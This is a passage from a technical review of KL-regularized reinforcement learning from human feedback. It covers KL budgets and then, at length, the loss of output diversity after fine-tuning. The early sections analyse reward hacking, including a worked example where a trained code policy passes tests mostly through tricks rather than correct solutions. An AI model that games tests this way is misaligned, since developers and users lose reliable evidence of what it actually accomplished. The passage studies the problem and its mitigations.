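where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held for different proxy sizes and noise levels, both with best-of-n sampling and with exponential reweighting.

Their theory treats the gold rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Under this assumption, no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean. Raising K beyond about log M therefore only lets the policy exploit errors in the reward.

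Unlike the maximum entropy principle, this rule gives developers a reason to prefer one KL budget to another. However, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. The rule is also approximate. It depends on how far comparisons for one prompt help with others, and it assumes the light tails of a normal distribution.

Other recent work finds that a KL penalty helps but is seldom the best defence. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Training without a safeguard usually improved only modestly on the starting model, and training with a KL penalty did reasonably well. Penalizing large gradients instead did better in most runs, most clearly when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference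 model did slightly better. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) attributes reward hacking to reward models that generalize badly. It replaces the token-level KL penalty with a penalty on the reward model's internal representation of a response, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

### The penalty or the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad reward but does not repair the reward. Either a different penalty or a repaired reward would be enough to make the flawed response that scores 10,000 unlikely. The table gives that response's probability under each combination of penalty and reward, with β = 1 for both penalties.

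| Measured reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Quantilizer, q = .01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As scored | nearly 1 | .00005 | .000001 |
| Clipped at 10 | .0002 | .00000006 | .000001 |

Changing the penalty doesn't help when real and false successes get the same reward, as with the right answers that π_ref reached by faulty reasoning. Suppose the reward is 1 for code that passes its tests and 0 otherwise. On some hard task, π_ref writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts and passes the tests by a trick once in 1,000. All three methods keep this 1-to-10 ratio of correct solutions to tricks. With a KL penalty and β = 0.1, the policy passes 96% of the time, and ten in every eleven passes are tricks, a share that only better tests would reduce.

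The false reward is therefore the main cause of these failures, since none of them would occur if the measured reward were right. When the errors are rare and large, the entropy term also contributes, because its logarithm puts only a small penalty on multiplying a rare response's probability by a million. Shore and Johnson's system independence axiom singles out the logarithm, so the property that keeps separate tasks independent also causes this weakness.

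Jaynes's rule assumes its constraints are true. This is a reasonable idealization for the reported average of a die's rolls, because an error in that average stays the same size however the reasoner uses it. But the higher the developer sets a required reward, the more the policy has to rely on responses that the reward model overrates.

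## Loss of diversity after fine-tuning

Even when the reward is accurate, fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than the models they started from. Researchers who train models to reason measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) summarizes the common finding that training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the original model's level. This seems to conflict with the maximum entropy principle, which is meant to keep every option the reward leaves open. Either the Gibbs policy is itself concentrated on a few answers, or training produces some other policy, and only the first explanation would count against the target.

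### Nine to one at every temperature

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself causes the loss of diversity. Under the Gibbs policy, the odds between two responses are their odds under π_ref times exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward. Suppose a question has two correct answers with reference probabilities of .09 and .01, and both earn a reward of 1. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer, but the odds between the two correct answers are nine to one whatever the value of β.

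If the rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.01 multiplies the odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the factor is about 10^43. The table shows how often the policy gives the rarer answer when it gives one of the two.

| β | Equal rewards | Rarer answer better by 0.1 | Commoner answer better by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 9% |
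| 0.1 | 10% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 94% | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% | 0.0005% |

Two answers with different rewards are equally likely at only one temperature, which is about 0.046 here. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by training a simulated policy over 100 tokens. According to the formula, the more likely of two good regions would change at a β of about 0.13, and the change occurred somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

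So with graded rewards and a small β, a model can lose variety because training succeeded. Suppose two initially equally likely responses have rewards of 1 and 0.9. Whether the loss of variety is a defect depends on whether that 0.1 gap reflects a real difference in quality. If it does, a developer who wants the better answer gets it. If the gap is noise in the reward model, then β, which the maximum entropy principle does not set, is too small. In this example, a β of 0.01 is equivalent to requiring an average reward of 0.9999955, and few developers would set a reward constraint that high. A developer content with an average of 0.99 would get the worse response 10% of the time.

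The case against the target is much weaker when the correct answers have equal rewards. If exp(1/β) is 16, the Gibbs policy gives the two correct answers probabilities of .576 and .064. The rarer answer is still much less likely than the other, but it is more than six times as likely as before, and the chance that it appears in ten attempts rises from 10% to 48%. With a reward of 1 or 0, the target makes every correct answer more likely, so its pass@k on the training problems is never lower than the original model's for any k. If pass@k falls on those problems, either training did not reach the target, or the objective had no KL penalty and so did not favor any particular policy among those that are always correct. On new problems, pass@k also depends on how training generalizes.

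### A probability too small to matter

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) is more optimistic about the penalty. It concludes that the model cannot collapse, because the Gibbs policy gives a nonzero probability to every action that the reference allows. But that probability can be very small. In the last cell of the table, the rarer answer's share is about 1 in 198,000, so a user would need about 137,000 draws for an even chance of seeing it. A language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability with or without a penalty, so full support does not distinguish a varied model from a collapsed one.

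Swapping the arguments of the KL penalty reduces the concentration but does not prevent it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under the swapped penalty, the combined probability of all strategies except the best is at most β/Δ times their combined reference probability, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best reward and any of theirs. For two strategies that start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, the worse one keeps about 5% of the probability, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty. Under either penalty, answers with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference policy.

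### Raising the reward of rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the target by changing the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), picks a good response z that π_ref gives often and assigns every response y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

The second term cancels π_ref(y) in the Gibbs formula, so all good responses become equally likely. In the example with equal rewards and β = 0.01, adding only 0.022 to the rarer answer's reward makes it as likely as the other. MARA thus keeps the maximum entropy form but replaces π_ref with a uniform reference over good responses, much as preference matching uses a uniform reference over meaningful responses.

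MARA's target also has the problems of a uniform reference. Paraphrases count as separate options, and if a program checks only the final number, most responses under the exact target would be nonsense that ends in the right number. MARA presumably works because training seldom samples such nonsense and stops while the policy is still far from this target.

In the first test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any correctly formatted answer. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the ordinary target, the Gibbs policy, keeps the original model's odds between them. A run that settled on 2 reversed those odds, so the experiment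 is at least partly evidence that training missed its target.

The second test used open-ended questions and a learned reward. RLOO is the training algorithm to which the researchers added MARA.

| Model | Score from a separate reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.17 | .413 | .220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | .514 | .192 | 3.88 |
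| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | .543 | .186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, swapped KL penalty | 1.60 | .568 | .193 | 4.62 |

Every kind of training made the wording more varied but the meaning less varied, so a study that counted only word sequences would have reported a gain in diversity. MARA improved the scores but did not restore the variety of meaning. In the last column, only MARA with the swapped penalty differs from the original model by more than one standard error, which is about 0.25 for each figure. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more distinct high-reward molecules than the standard method, with about the same structural variety.

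### When the model cannot represent the target

When the reward is 1 or 0, the Gibbs policy approaches π_ref conditioned on success as β goes to 0. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. It can be hard for a network to represent. For example, a program can check a factorization by multiplying, but a model that always gives the right factors has to be able to factor.

Training then has to choose among imperfect substitutes, which it ranks by their divergence from the Gibbs policy π_β. For two policies π and π′ with success rates s and s′, Dymetman shows that

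KL(π‖π_β) − KL(π′‖π_β) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_ref) − (s − s′)/β.

Only the last term depends on β, so when β is small, the policy with the higher success rate has the higher penalized reward, however little it resembles the filtered model. One of the paper's examples has five outputs, three of them correct. The first policy is correct 93% of the time and divides its correct outputs exactly as the filtered model does. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives one particular output 88% of the time. Below a β of about 0.064, the second has the higher penalized reward. The arguments for the Gibbs policy apply only to that exact distribution, not to the achievable policy with the smallest divergence from it.

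Dymetman's main demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and counts a sequence as correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the reference model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of third token depends only on the second, not the first. At a β of 0.2, 97% of its outputs are 000, 111 or 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. At a β of 0.1, 97% are 000. The filtered model would give the other six correct sequences about half the probability.

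Some of this loss is unavoidable. If the third token depends only on the second, a model that is always correct can produce at most one sequence for each middle token, or three in all. The further shrinkage from three sequences to one happened because gradient ascent did not find a better policy that the model can approximate arbitrarily closely. That policy divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in π_ref's proportions. Like a policy that produces only 000, it is always correct, but it is closer to π_ref, so its penalized reward is higher at every β. Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a model that can represent the filtered distribution, and finds that starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse.

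The restricted model can cover all nine correct sequences, but it then produces many incorrect ones too. The version with the smallest KL(filtered‖π) is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. Dymetman presents the general mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and a large language model is far more flexible than the restricted model. It is still unknown how much of the diversity lost in practice this mechanism explains.

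### Does maximizing expected reward cause collapse?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself. Their theorem concerns a model with one adjustable score, or logit, for each outcome, which exact gradient ascent trains without sampling noise or a penalty. The log odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

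p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄),

where r̄ is the current average reward. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the commoner one gains faster.

The effect is large in the example with two correct answers. The equations can be solved by assuming a single wrong answer with a probability of .90.

| Success rate | Odds between the correct answers | Probability of the rarer one |
|---|---|---|
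| 10% (reference) | 9:1 | .010 |
| 50% | 25:1 | .019 |
| 90% | 73:1 | .012 |
| 99% | 238:1 | .004 |

The probability of the rarer answer rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The Gibbs policy with a 99% success rate would give it a probability of 0.099.

For equally good answers, collapse depends on the optimizer and regularization, although Sinha and colleagues conclude that it is inevitable whatever the choice of either. All policies that are always correct have the same expected reward, so maximizing it gives no reason to prefer the collapsed ones. The factors p_i and p_j appear in their equation because the method follows the gradient with respect to the logits. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, changes the log odds at the rate r_i − r_j, so equally rewarded answers that start at nine to one stay there. (The paper's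 abstract describes the dynamics this way.) A KL penalty also changes the equation, because it pushes the odds back toward those of the reference policy. When some answers are better than others, maximizing expected reward without a penalty does favour the best answer alone.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. The resulting policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. This is also a Gibbs policy, with a uniform reference, log r as the reward and β equal to 1. In a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7, GRPO with an entropy bonus went to the first goal nearly every time, while the scaled version continued to reach both. The optimal policy under an exact entropy bonus over whole paths would send 83% of the trips that reach a goal to the first, so GRPO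 favored that goal more than its objective called for.

They also fine-tuned language models on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid hypotheses, and measured the share of the valid hypotheses that each trained model produced. On causal graphs, the share averaged over five runs rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with scaling. It rose from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on Boolean programs.

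The drug design results are harder to interpret. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, the standard method found about one molecule with a reward above 0.8 in 5,000 evaluations, while the version with scaling found 1,478. GX-Chen and colleagues used the standard method as their baseline on a task of the same name, and it found its first hundred such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must differ in some important way.

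### Noise that accumulates

Random sampling can reduce variety even if no answer has an advantage. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and a noisy update moves it to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal chance. Each answer's probability is still one half on average, but the entropy has fallen from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that such losses accumulate in expectation when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, provided that entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update. In their experiments, entropy fell even when every sample earned a reward of −1, though one might expect penalizing every sample to spread the probability out.

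They also point out that lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean less variety among correct answers. Suppose a problem has four equally likely correct answers and 100 equally likely wrong ones. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% cuts the total entropy from 4.61 to 2.03 nats, but the four correct answers remain equally likely. The harmful loss is the loss of variety among correct answers, so their conditional KL penalty applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of those answers, not to changes in the success rate.

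In an experiment that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the conditional penalty preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty while allowing a higher success rate. Training without any penalty did best on problems like those in the training set but collapsed on a much harder set. When the reward is 1 or 0, the conditional penalty protects the same property that the Gibbs policy would have had, so its success suggests that ordinary training was losing that property.

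### Matching a distribution directly

Other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. A policy too simple to cover all the peaks of a target tends to settle on one peak when trained to minimize KL(π‖target), and to spread over all of them when trained to minimize KL(target‖π). *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the root cause of collapse in reasoning models. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, because both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so a flexible enough model can reach the target by minimizing either one.

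Li and colleagues add a term to GRPO that pulls the policy's relative probabilities within each sampled group toward exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. On optimization problems such as route planning, the solution-quality score rose from 40.1% to 43.9% with text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. Gains in quality are evidence of better search and only indirectly of variety. The added term also gives equally rewarded samples equal weight instead of π_ref's weights, so the comparison changes both the target and the divergence.

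Dymetman describes a cleaner comparison, in which Kruszewski, Dymetman and colleagues trained models toward a single target, the filtered model, using a range of divergences between the two directions of KL divergence. Divergences closer to KL(filtered‖π) gave more variety but somewhat lower precision. Because the target was the same throughout, it cannot explain these differences.

Some training methods do have a target that sharpens the original odds. In self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville derive the exact optimum in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). This optimum favours answers that resemble the solutions shown. If the solutions shown are nine to one for the more common answer, and the copy gives the answer it has seen with probability .9 and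 the other correct one with probability .01, then the optimum without a KL penalty has odds of 37:1. In a simulation with two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation collapsed onto one of them at every β, while GRPO kept both whenever β was positive.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs in which each route passes through a different category, such as birds or fruits. Self-distillation did well on a single attempt, but extra attempts rarely solved anything new, and it failed completely on graphs where some of the easy routes were broken. GRPO produced more varied routes, though the variety was still low. It increased greatly when the researchers added a reward for using categories that the other attempts in the group had not used. Such a reward depends on the whole group, so it cannot be written as a fixed r(y). A Gibbs policy over single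 responses draws each attempt independently, so it cannot choose the second attempt to differ from the first.
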